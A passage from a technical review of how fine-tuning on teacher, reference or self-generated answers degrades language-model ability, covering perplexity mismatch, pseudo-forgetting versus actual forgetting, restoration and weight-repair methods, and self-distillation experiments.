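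$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i \;=\; -\sum_i q_i \log q_i \;+\; \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The student's average loss on the teacher's answers is the sum of the teacher's entropy, which would remain even if the student predicted the teacher perfectly, and the mismatch between teacher and student. Averaged over examples, training pushes up the score of token *i* in proportion to $q_i - p_i$, the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's, so the corrections cancel out when the two agree.

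If the next number is equally likely to be any of the 900 three-digit numbers, and the student predicts exactly that distribution, its loss is 6.8 and its perplexity 900, but training has nothing to correct. If the teacher instead always opens with a phrase whose first token the student gives a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is only 2.3 and the perplexity 10, but every example pushes the student in the same direction. The number lists are therefore strong evidence against perplexity as a predictor of the damage, but only weak evidence against mismatch between teacher and student as its cause.

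With an open-weight teacher, researchers can measure the mismatch alone by subtracting the teacher's average loss on its own text from the student's average loss on the same text. The studies here all used the student's full loss, without this subtraction.

### Strong teachers and weak students

A teacher's ability only partly predicts how much its answers harm a student. The LessWrong researchers fitted a line relating each student's loss of ability to the difference in test scores between teacher and student. The line predicts a substantial loss even when the two score equally. Most of the fit came from Llama models, which are weak at maths and whose replies tended to harm other students. Without them the correlation was 0.389, so the difference in scores accounts for about 15% of the variation in loss. Replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made the Qwen students worse, even though both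 models are much stronger than those students.

The same thing can happen inside the trained domain. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to apply rules and facts from long documents in its prompt. They had teachers answer 9,625 questions about altered public documents, and tested the students on CL-bench, which has 1,899 such tasks. The lengths in the table are median token counts.

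| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's reasoning length | Student's reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | 13.7 | – | 3,026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |

Kimi-K3, the strongest teacher, produced the weakest student, though its student is indistinguishable from GLM-5.2's given a standard error of about 0.9 points. The students learned to reason for about as long as their teachers, but not as well. Kimi-K3 can reason briefly and still answer well. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who refuses personal questions, and a user asked whether he had a spare screw at home. Both Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T answered correctly. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and missed the rule about personal questions, while Qwen3.8-2.4T's student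 went through the rules in 408 tokens and followed them.

Every student gained at least 6 points on CL-bench, so the choice of teacher affected only the size of the gain. On some instruction-following tests, which are outside the trained domain, it also affected whether the score rose or fell. The score on AdvancedIF fell from 59.6 to 50.6 with GLM-5.2's answers and rose to 62.9 with Qwen3.8-2.4T's. The best teacher for this student came from the student's own family, like the best repairer in the maths study, so similarity may explain as much of the difference between teachers as length does. *Learning to Learn from Context* reports no perplexity figures that could settle the question.

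### Leaving out the unlikely tokens

If unlikely wording causes the damage, removing it should prevent the damage. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* with a method called selective token masking. The untuned model calculates the probability of every token in the reference answers once, and the training loss then leaves out each token with a probability below 0.4 (a perplexity above 2.5). This removes between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens.

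In these experiments, small instruct models were trained with LoRA on either 374 Python problems from MBPP or competition problems from MATH, using the solutions supplied with each dataset. The experiments meet the conditions for a drop in in-domain performance better than most, although the models were only moderately good at the tasks.

| Model and training domain | Untuned | Plain SFT | Masked |
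|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Python | 51.1 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, maths | 28.1 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Python | 59.3 | 57.9 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 31.4 | 25.8 | 33.4 |

Plain SFT lowered all four scores, and masking brought each back to its starting level or slightly above. The recovery depended on which tokens were masked. For Gemma on Python, masking a random quarter of the tokens still left a relative drop of 15.6%, and masking the most predictable quarter left a drop of 18.7%.

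Masking also made the models change much less. The size of the LoRA change in Llama 3 8B fell from 17.75 to 0.55, so the benefit could come from the smaller change. Wu, Tam and colleagues tested this by limiting the weight change in ordinary training to about the same size. Most of these runs did worse than masking, but the run with the closest match in size improved the Python score by 2.9%, against 3.1% for masking, a difference of less than one test problem. Masking therefore did no better on the in-domain score than limiting the weight change, though that run lost far more performance on other tasks.

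Lower perplexity did not always help. When Llama 3 8B reworded the Python solutions in its own style, their perplexity fell from 4.83 to 1.69, but training on them lowered its score to 54.1, compared with 57.9 after training on the original solutions. The reworded set was slightly smaller, at 327 examples, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap in scores.

In a rare direct test of correctness from the same study, Wu, Tam and colleagues trained each model on Python programs it had written itself, either all correct or all wrong. Llama 3 8B scored 60.6 with the correct programs and 56.1 with the wrong ones, so correctness mattered for that model. Gemma 2 2B scored 50.0 with the correct programs and 49.7 with the wrong ones, whereas training on the correct solutions supplied with the dataset had lowered its score to 40.0. For Gemma, wrong answers in familiar wording did much less harm than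 correct answers in unfamiliar wording.

### An experiment that could separate them

In nearly all of these comparisons, the writer's habits, the perplexity and the quality of the answers changed together. A cleaner experiment would start with a model that has little headroom and is known to get worse, such as Qwen3-8B in programming, and give it four sets of correct answers to the same questions:

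| | Student's way of working | Teacher's way of working |
|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | The student's ordinary answers | The most predictable of many teacher answers |
| High perplexity | The student's answers, reworded with unusual vocabulary | Less predictable teacher answers |

If perplexity causes the damage, models trained on the bottom-row sets should lose more than those trained on the top-row sets in both columns. If an unfamiliar way of working causes it, models trained on the right-hand sets should lose more at equal perplexity. A fifth set, with wrong answers as predictable as the student's own, would show how much correctness matters. The runs should use plain SFT at several learning rates and report the untuned score on the same test items.

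Parts of the grid already have results. The thirds in *The Signal is in the Steps* compare the two cells of the right-hand column, where higher perplexity did more harm. The pirate replies in the LessWrong experiments resemble the bottom-left cell and did little damage, but the students trained on chat rather than the tested domain. No one has compared the two columns at equal perplexity on a strong model. The closest attempt, the comparison of GPT-5.2's two prompts, used a weak base model and DFT.

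The sets of answers being compared would need similar lengths and similar numbers of very unlikely tokens as well as the same average perplexity, because a few extremely unlikely tokens can produce the same average as many slightly unlikely ones. The result would determine what to do with a teacher's answers. If the damage depends only on how predictable the answers are, discarding the least predictable ones should be enough. If it depends on whether the answers follow the student's own way of working, someone has to rewrite them to do so.

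## Whether the ability is lost or only unused

A developer whose model has got worse after fine-tuning can discard it or try to repair it. Repair takes little work if the model still has the ability but has stopped using it. If the ability is lost, repair may take as much work as teaching it did. Test scores don't show which has happened, because the model gets the question wrong either way.

To find out whether an ability is lost or only unused, researchers give the fine-tuned model some help that could not have taught it the missing skill, such as a little training on unrelated text, and check whether its score recovers. Most of these tests measure skills outside the trained domain, so they give direct evidence about forgetting but only indirect evidence about drops within that domain.

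### Restoring a model with its own earlier replies

The LessWrong researchers lowered several students' maths scores by training them on chat replies from Llama-3.1-8B. They then briefly trained the damaged students on replies those students had written to general chat requests before the damage. These replies had nothing to do with the maths tests, but training on them usually restored most of the lost score quickly. A few general replies can't teach a model competition maths, so the students had probably kept the ability.

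LoRA might only strengthen or weaken existing abilities, while training all the weights could overwrite them, so the researchers repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning. The Qwen students recovered completely, but Llama-3.3-70B recovered only partly. Its partial recovery is some of the best evidence in these experiments that ability was lost rather than unused, though a longer restoration might have achieved more.

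In another test, the researchers left the weights unchanged and began the damaged model's answer with text it had written before fine-tuning, a technique called prefilling. The model then continued from there. The opening of a good solution gives any model a hint, so they gave the same Qwen text to Llama models for comparison. The damaged Qwen model improved much faster than the Llama models, which suggests that much of its gain came from ability it still had.

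The mode-label experiment suggests the same thing. Its students got worse only under the label that marked the teacher's replies, so one set of weights can hold both the intact and the damaged behaviour. However, those students also practised their own replies throughout, which an ordinary fine-tuned model does not do, and this may have protected the ability.

### What repeated attempts and reinforcement learning can show

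If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

The LessWrong researchers gave Qwen3-30B-A3B up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, before and after training it on Llama-3.1-8B's replies. The gap between the two versions narrowed with more attempts but did not close.

The formula shows why this result is hard to interpret:

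| Chance of success per attempt | Solved within 1 attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 27% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model whose chance of solving a problem has fallen from 20% to 5% looks badly damaged when it gets one attempt and almost unharmed when it gets 64. The gap between the original and fine-tuned models would therefore narrow with more attempts as long as the fine-tuned model kept some chance of success. The remaining gap could come from problems the fine-tuned model can no longer solve, or from problems it now solves once in 200 attempts.

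Repeated attempts can also reveal a loss that doesn't show up in a single attempt. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes SFT runs in which the single-attempt score kept rising while the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts fell. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but had lost some of the variety it needed for the others. The same thing happened in an earlier study that trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so this loss can occur within the trained domain.

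Another in-domain measure overstates how much a model forgets. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) covers Qwen2.5 models at two sizes, fine-tuned for reasoning. An earlier saved copy had correctly answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions that the final model got wrong, depending on the model and the test. But a model with a steady 20% chance of solving a problem would solve it in at least one of eight earlier copies 83% of the time, so some of these "forgotten" solutions must be luck.

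The LessWrong researchers also tried to recover the lost scores through reinforcement learning on olympiad problems. This worked for only some students, and the researchers suspect that better settings would have recovered more. Reinforcement learning depends on the model's own successes, so a model that seldom succeeds has little to learn from even if it still has the ability. The failure to recover some students' scores is therefore weak evidence that those students lost the ability.

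### Pseudo-forgetting and actual forgetting

Before these experiments, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) concluded in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and a few steps of further training on a related task can bring a hidden ability back.

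Zhang, Cao and colleagues found in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing* (2024) that this holds only for a while. They trained LLaMA-2 models on general instructions for ten epochs, then tried to restore the model saved at each epoch by training it for one epoch on about 40,000 passages of web text similar to the text used in pretraining. They chose passages to which the untuned model already assigned high probability, so that this training would teach as little as possible. Then they compared scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC.

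Most of the tuned 7B models scored below the untuned one. For models tuned for up to about four epochs, restoration brought the score back to the original level or above it. Zhang and colleagues call this recoverable loss pseudo-forgetting. Models tuned for longer stayed below the original even after restoration, which they call actual forgetting. In the 13B model, actual forgetting began after about two epochs.

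The restored models' perplexity on web text returned to the untuned level however long the fine-tuning had lasted, so the restoration had brought back the old text pattern even in the later models. The accuracy they were still missing was therefore probably a separate loss, although a longer restoration might have recovered it. The differences were small, with all of the 7B model's MMLU scores falling between roughly 41% and 47%. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models memorised more of the training data with each epoch, which they suggest contributed to the actual forgetting.

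In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on data about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To test what the model still knew, they retrained it for one epoch on questions about half of the original people, then tested it on the other half. If it had really forgotten the other half, it would have scored close to zero, because the retraining contained nothing about them. It scored nearly 100% when they retrained it after the first 150 training steps, and 96% when they did so at the end of training. Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed while it learned the new people also left accuracy on the original people at 44% instead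 of 11%.

Results are harder to interpret when the prompt includes help. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks, then gave them the opening part of a correct explanation for questions from earlier tasks. Llama-2-13B needed the first 40% of the explanation to return steadily to its old score, and Qwen2-0.5B needed 80%. Sun and colleagues found that anything beyond the first 20% starts to reveal information about the answer, so these models may have relied on those hints. The LessWrong prefilling test has the same weakness, so its comparison with Llama matters.

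Sun and colleagues then searched for meaningless strings of characters to add to each question. With the right string, the models correctly answered more than 90% of the questions they had forgotten. However, for each question, the search looked for a string that would produce the correct answer or the start of a correct explanation. Some of the tasks have only two or three possible answers, so such a search might find a string that produces the right one even if the model can no longer work it out.

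### A test with lost reasoning

The best later test concerns reasoning and uses the version of Qwen3.5-9B-Base that Sheikh had trained on repeated maths solutions. That version did very badly after 20 training steps on puzzles with bare answers. Twenty steps on everyday instructions did less damage, but still lowered its maths score from 95.4% to 59.3%, even when Sheikh opened the reasoning trace for it. The score of the version trained on each solution only once barely changed.

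Sheikh then tried several ways of closing the gap between the two versions, after writing down in advance which results would count as lost ability:

| Help given to the damaged model | Loss recovered, after instructions | Loss recovered, after puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Wait" when it stopped too early | 41% | 6.5% |
| Not letting it stop before closing its reasoning trace | 43% | −5% |
| Five steps of training on new maths solutions | 98% | about the same |
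| Twenty steps of training on general replies with reasoning | 98% | 97% |

By Sheikh's rule, the first two rows meant that the ability was lost, but the retraining results showed that it was not. The general replies in the last row came from the untuned model and contained almost no maths, so retraining on them could only have restored the habit of reasoning. Nearly the same remedy worked in the LessWrong experiments. The retraining results also show that prompting can badly underestimate what a model can still do.

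Skills newly learned through fine-tuning may be easier to destroy. Sheikh also trained models to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which the untuned model could almost never do. They learned to solve between 38% and 66% of new problems, but twenty training steps on everyday instructions erased the skill, regardless of how they had learned it.

### A shared shift and a slow erosion

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) explains how a model could quickly stop giving correct answers while losing the underlying knowledge only slowly. Suppose a model knows where thousands of people live, half in one group of cities and half in another. It then learns about new people who all live in the second group. The quickest way to improve is to make every second-group city more likely for everyone. That pushes the internal representations of all the old facts in the same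 direction, so the model starts giving wrong cities for people in the first group. But the representations keep their positions relative to one another, so the information is still there.

In the small models, this shared shift partly reversed once the models had learned the new people individually, and many of the old answers came back without retraining. Training also made small changes specific to each old fact, which kept accumulating and caused a slower loss that did not reverse.

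Palit and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, using facts it already knew. When the model learned invented people with random attributes, its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined. When it learned which companies make certain real products, its recall of the old facts never recovered on its own. The researchers attribute this to the shared shift staying useful, because the kind of product helps predict the kind of company that makes it.

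They then split each change that fine-tuning had made to a weight matrix into components and removed the strongest one from the model. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random component of the same size had no such effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, and the slow decline remained. The result agrees with the two stages that Zhang and colleagues described, but the experiment tested facts, not reasoning, in a single small language model.

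Whether an ability is lost may also depend on how much spare capacity the model has. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) pretrained small models on English and Spanish and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. Models already near capacity after pretraining could not learn new information without overwriting old knowledge.

### Feature interference

Chen and colleagues proposed a different theory in November 2026, in which fine-tuning blurs distinctions that pretraining had built up. A model's internal state at each token is a list of numbers, and a feature is a direction in that space that stands for some meaning, such as "contract" or "dispute". Models seem to have many more features than numbers in the list, so the directions can't all be at right angles. If *h* is the internal state, $a_i$ the strength of feature *i* and $f_i$ its direction, then reading feature *i*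 gives

$$f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j \,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small in pretraining because the text is so varied that any two features seldom appear together, and the model keeps their directions nearly at right angles.

Narrow training data changes this. In a set of legal cases, "contract" and "dispute" might appear together almost every time, so the model can merge them into one direction halfway between the two without doing worse on that data. But when a document mentions a contract and no dispute, the merged direction gives both features half strength, so the model treats the text as partly about a dispute. This can change its answer. If the correct next token has a score of 5.0 and a rival has 4.6, a stray signal that adds 0.5 to the rival raises it to 5.1, above the correct token.

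Their remedy, the AEGIS loss, limits how far each correct token's lead over its rivals can move. For a correct token *j* and a rival *k*, the lead is

$$\rho_{j,k} = \frac{z_j - z_k}{\lVert W_j - W_k \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert}$$

where *z* is a token's score and $W_j$ the weights that compute token *j*'s score from *h*. Before fine-tuning, a program records the untuned model's leads on a varied set of general examples and sets an allowed range for each. Suppose a lead starts at 0.30 with an allowed change of 0.05. A fall to 0.27 costs nothing, while a fall to 0.22 is 0.03 beyond the limit and adds to the loss. If the leads over all the rivals grow together, the program ignores the shared growth, but it still penalises a shared fall. The full loss adds this penalty to the ordinary loss on both the domain data and the general examples.

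The table shows results for training on GSM8K. The general score is the average over 44 other benchmarks.

| Model | GSM8K, ordinary loss | GSM8K, AEGIS | General, ordinary loss | General, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 73.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.5 | 80.1 | 55.3 | 58.4 |

The ordinary runs also trained on the general examples, so AEGIS was compared with a method that already limits forgetting. It took about 1.3 times as much computation. On Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues also counted how often a rival token overtook the correct one on general text after the GSM8K training. AEGIS reduced these cases by a third, from 2.32 million to 1.55 million. That supports the last step of the theory, in which rivals overtake correct tokens, but it doesn't show that features had merged.

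The theory is about abilities outside the trained domain, but Chen and colleagues report one result that is relevant to in-domain drops. On four training tasks, AEGIS gave higher accuracy on held-out target questions than the ordinary loss did, although its loss on the target training data was no lower. They interpret this as a sign of less overfitting.

If training had merged two features, a few steps on general text could hardly separate them again. The quick recoveries in the LessWrong and Sheikh experiments therefore suggest that merging was not the main cause of the damage there. Palit and colleagues also found that old facts barely moved relative to one another during the collapse, which is the opposite of merging. Feature interference may better explain the slower, lasting loss.

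### Repairing the weights directly

If a developer still has the untuned weights, repair may not need any training. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, also split each weight change into components, but they kept the strong ones and removed the many weak ones as noise. For a square matrix, the cutoff was about 2.9 times the median strength. They tested this on two small models, each fine-tuned on seven tasks. Where fine-tuning had lowered a score on another benchmark by at least 3 points, the repair recovered 81% of the loss on average. The models kept 97% of their scores on the tasks they were trained on. Blending the fine-tuned model with the untuned one recovered 76% and lost more of the gains fine-tuning had brought on other benchmarks.

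Palit and colleagues recovered lost abilities by removing the strongest component of the change made by fine-tuning, while Abro and Tahir recovered them by removing the weakest components. Their settings differed, since Palit and colleagues chose new facts whose answers would push every old fact in the same direction. These results therefore do not yet support a general rule about which part of the change does the harm.

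These repairs also don't prove that the tuned model had kept the ability, because they put back part of the untuned weights. Undoing the whole change would restore the ability even if tuning had erased it. *HyperRepair* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving the tuned weights fixed and adding a small network that corrects the model's internal states. It brought tuned models to 93.4% of the untuned models' average general score while keeping 99.5% of their domain score. But the added network could itself supply some of the missing ability.

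### Trying restoration before discarding a model

Because prompts can miss an ability that a few training steps bring back, a developer should try a short restoration before giving up on a tuned model:

1. Check whether the model still finishes its reasoning, using accuracy on replies with a valid trace, as in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*.
2. Have the untuned model answer a few hundred general requests, with its reasoning included if it is a reasoning model. Leave out questions from the domain being tested, so that the restoration can't teach the missing skill.
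3. Train the tuned model on these replies, testing it every few steps on held-out domain questions. Give the untuned model the same training for comparison.
4. Measure the tuned model's loss on other replies by the untuned model, to see whether its old way of writing has returned.

If the score recovers, the model still had the ability. If the old way of writing returns but the score doesn't recover, the model has probably lost some of the ability, as in the later epochs of Zhang and colleagues' runs. If neither returns, the restoration was too short to show whether the ability was lost.

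A full recovery is not enough reason to keep the tuned model, because the developer already has the untuned one. Suppose the untuned model solves 55% of the domain's problems, the tuned model 41% and the restored model 55%. The restored model is worth keeping only if it has kept something useful from the reference answers, such as a required format or new facts.

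## Whether training on the model's own answers avoids the damage

Avoiding the damage is easier than repairing it. If it comes from a mismatch between the reference answers and what the model would write, the obvious way to avoid it is own-answer training, which means fine-tuning the model on answers it wrote itself. In the experiments below, results ranged from a gain of 13 points to the loss of more than half of a model's score. Much of the difference depends on what the model had access to while writing the answers.

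### Own answers to one example problem

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. In the reference answer, the 33 multiples of 3 plus the 20 multiples of 5, minus the 6 multiples of both, give 47.

- In rejection sampling, the model attempts the problem several times without seeing the reference. One attempt adds 33 and 20 and answers 53. Another also reaches 53, then continues "Wait, I have counted 15 twice" and corrects the total to 47. A program checks the results, discards the first attempt and keeps the second for training.
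- In self-distillation, the model sees the reference and restates it in its own words. It might write that it counts 33 multiples of 3, adds 20 multiples of 5, and subtracts the 6 it has counted twice. There is no false start, because the model knew the solution before it began.
- In reference-guided generation, the model sees all or part of the reference as a hint but has to solve the problem from the beginning. If the hint gives only the two counts, the model still has to notice the overlap.

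Self-distillation and reference-guided generation differ only in the prompt, including how much of the reference it contains. A model given a complete solution may paraphrase it even when instructed to work independently.

### What the model's own answers can teach

SFT's corrections cancel out on average when the training answers are unfiltered samples from the model's ordinary output. Anything the model learns must therefore come from whatever makes the training set differ from that output, such as a filter, a reference or unusual sampling settings.

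In rejection sampling, the model can learn only from the removal of its wrong answers. If it solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, removing the wrong ones makes each correct solution four times as common in the training set as in its ordinary output. The model can become more reliable on that problem, but it sees no solution that it could not already write. The table shows what happens when the model attempts each problem four times.

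| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that the problem stays in the training set | Most that training could add |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | almost 100% | 5 points |
| 50% | 94% | 50 points |
| 5% | 19% | 95 points |
| 0% | 0% | 100 points |

The problems a model could learn the most from are the most likely to be dropped. Qian, Yang and colleagues lost about two thirds of their 100,000 maths problems this way, even with eight attempts at each.

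In the programming experiment by Huang and colleagues, training on the best of five own attempts left Qwen3-8B's scores almost unchanged.

The answers may also need to come from the exact model being trained. Huang and colleagues built TESSY's answers with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as the student, then trained Qwen3-8B on them. Qwen3-8B scored 1.94 points lower on OJBench than when it trained on answers built with itself as the student. In the reverse swap, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 2.8 points lower. Both gaps are small enough that chance could explain them.

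### Gains from unchecked answers

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) got much better results on LiveCodeBench-V6 by training models on their own answers without checking any of them. They had six models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, changing the sampling temperature and limiting sampling to the likelier tokens. They then trained each model on its own solutions with plain SFT.

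| Model | Untuned | After training on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 |

All six also improved on a V5 set of 374 problems. The gains were largest on hard problems, where Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 18.3 to 33.6.

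One proposed explanation is that at some positions in code only one token is right and any other breaks the program, while at others, such as the start of a function, several approaches would work. Suppose the model gives the only right token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest over ten wrong ones. In a program with 100 such positions, it gets them all right only about 37% of the time. If the sampling software keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability, the wrong tokens never appear in the training answers, and training on those answers makes the model even less likely to produce them. Where the model gives two good approaches probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, the same rule keeps both.

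Lowering the temperature at test time also prevents slips, but it makes the model pick the same approach more often. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried many temperatures on the untuned Qwen3-30B-Instruct, and its score never rose above 43.5. They kept each model's recommended limits on which tokens it could sample, so stricter limits at test time might have recovered part of the gain.

The reasoning models gained only 2 to 5 points, close to the flat result that Huang and colleagues got from rejection sampling with Qwen3-8B. The training also lasted about 300 steps, roughly one pass through the data, compared with up to 5,600 steps for Huang and colleagues. The large gains came from instruct models that apparently had more ability than their ordinary output showed.

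### Rewriting the reference

Self-distillation can in principle teach a model something new, because the reference answer guides the response the model writes. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method as a remedy for forgetting in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The model receives each question with its reference answer and writes its own response. For maths, a program compares the two final answers. If they differ, the reference replaces the model's response in the training set, so the model still trains on unfamiliar wording for the problems it gets wrong.

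The experiments used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B-chat, a fairly weak instruct model, on one skill at a time.

| Trained skill | Untuned | Reference answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools (OpenFunctions) | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 13.4 | 18.9 | 18.3 |

Training on the reference answers did not lower any of these in-domain scores, so the experiment can't show that rewriting prevents an in-domain drop. The gap between reference and rewritten answers is one problem out of 164 in programming and probably two out of 112 in tool use. Rewriting mattered much more outside the trained skill. After training on tool use, the model's maths score fell to 21.5 with the reference answers and stayed at 29.1 with the rewritten ones. Forgetting shrank steadily as Yang, Pang and colleagues replaced more of the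 references with rewritten answers.

Rewriting harmed strong reasoning models. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, it lowered all four of Qwen3-8B's programming scores by 3.6 to 6.2 points.

### What a model stops writing when it can see the solution

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found a likely cause. They chose 100 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, solved in between an eighth and half of its attempts. They then gave the model varying amounts of help and counted how often it used ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

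| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Words of uncertainty per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer that the model had written with the solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A complete solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When given a complete solution, the model wrote short, confident answers with almost none of its usual doubting and checking. Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either without help or with a complete solution provided.

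| Training answers | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Own answers, written unaided | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Own answers, written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

This experiment meets all three conditions for an in-domain drop: a small dataset, a single domain and a model that already solved 92% of MATH-500. Its accuracy there fell by almost 27 points, which is far too large a drop on 500 problems to be chance. The model had written every training answer itself, and all of them were correct. The answers it wrote with the solution in view contained about a sixth as much text as the ones it wrote unaided, but training on them did far more damage.

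The damage probably occurs because the answers teach the model a way of working that depends on information it won't have at test time. In the counting problem, a model that has been given the solution goes straight to subtracting the 6. After training on many such answers, it also works straight through new problems without stopping to check, even though it has no solution to show what it has overlooked.

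To test whether losing the uncertainty caused the drop in ability, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during reinforcement learning. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. Other studies had found that banning such words only at test time barely changed accuracy, but training on confident answers may discourage the model from checking its work.

Instruct models like Llama-2-7B-chat didn't write long reasoning traces, so rewriting had little such reasoning to remove. This may be why self-distillation looked safe in 2024.

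### Partial hints

If a complete solution makes the model stop reasoning, a partial one might still help with hard problems while preserving the reasoning. In the table above, giving the model a solution without its reasoning trace raised accuracy from 30% to 78%, and the answers were nearly as long as unaided ones and contained nearly as many expressions of doubt.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, used hints of this kind. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 4,428 olympiad problems, each with the first 80% of the sentences in a human-written solution. This excerpt usually left out the final answer, and the prompt told the model to solve the problem itself. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 68.58% of the problems unaided and 70.82% with hints. It solved 5.85% of the problems, about 260, only with hints and 3.61% only without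 them. Many human solutions relied on advanced tools that the model could not follow, and the checking program also rejected some correct proofs.

The model was trained on its own correct answers to the hard problems, those it had solved in fewer than 4 of 16 unaided attempts. One version used only its unaided answers, and another also included answers it produced with hints. Training then continued with reinforcement learning, using 64 attempts per problem at each step.

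| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME24 | AIME25 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2 | 46.7 | 30.5 |
| Unaided answers | 62.1 | 46.8 | 31.3 |
| Unaided and hinted answers | 60.0 | 47.8 | 31.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
| Unaided answers, then reinforcement learning | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| Unaided and hinted answers, then reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

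Training on the model's own answers, whether hinted or unaided, caused no drop and raised the average by no more than about a point. Training directly on the human solutions gave much weaker results, both before and after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on hinted answers averaged 57.3 on the three tests, compared with 55.8 for both the model trained on unaided answers and the one with no fine-tuning. On tests this small, that 1.5-point difference could be due to chance.

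### On-policy distillation

Another way to use a teacher is on-policy distillation. The student answers a question, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position in that answer. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means that the student, in its current state, generates the training text.

If the student gives token *i* the probability $p_i$ and the teacher gives it $q_i$, the usual loss at one position is

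$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

When on-policy distillation weights each term of its loss by the student's own probability, it makes smaller corrections to tokens the student rarely writes. Suppose the student gives a phrase a probability of 0.01, while the teacher gives it 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1. SFT on the teacher's answers raises the phrase's score by 0.89 on average, while on-policy distillation raises it by only 0.07. However, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* found that a loss weighted by the teacher's probabilities worked best in practice, and its corrections are as large as those of SFT. With that loss, the only protection comes from applying the corrections to the student's own text.

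On-policy distillation can teach a student a lot from little data, but it also passes on the teacher's faults. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) compared it with SFT on filtered teacher answers, using models that read images as well as text. On questions about charts, where the teacher finished 99% of its solutions, on-policy distillation with a tenth of the data came within 1.4 points of SFT on the full dataset. On geometry problems, where the teacher left 22% of its solutions unfinished, it did 7.9 points worse than SFT, mostly because the student also began leaving solutions unfinished. SFT can avoid this because developers can remove unfinished answers before training.

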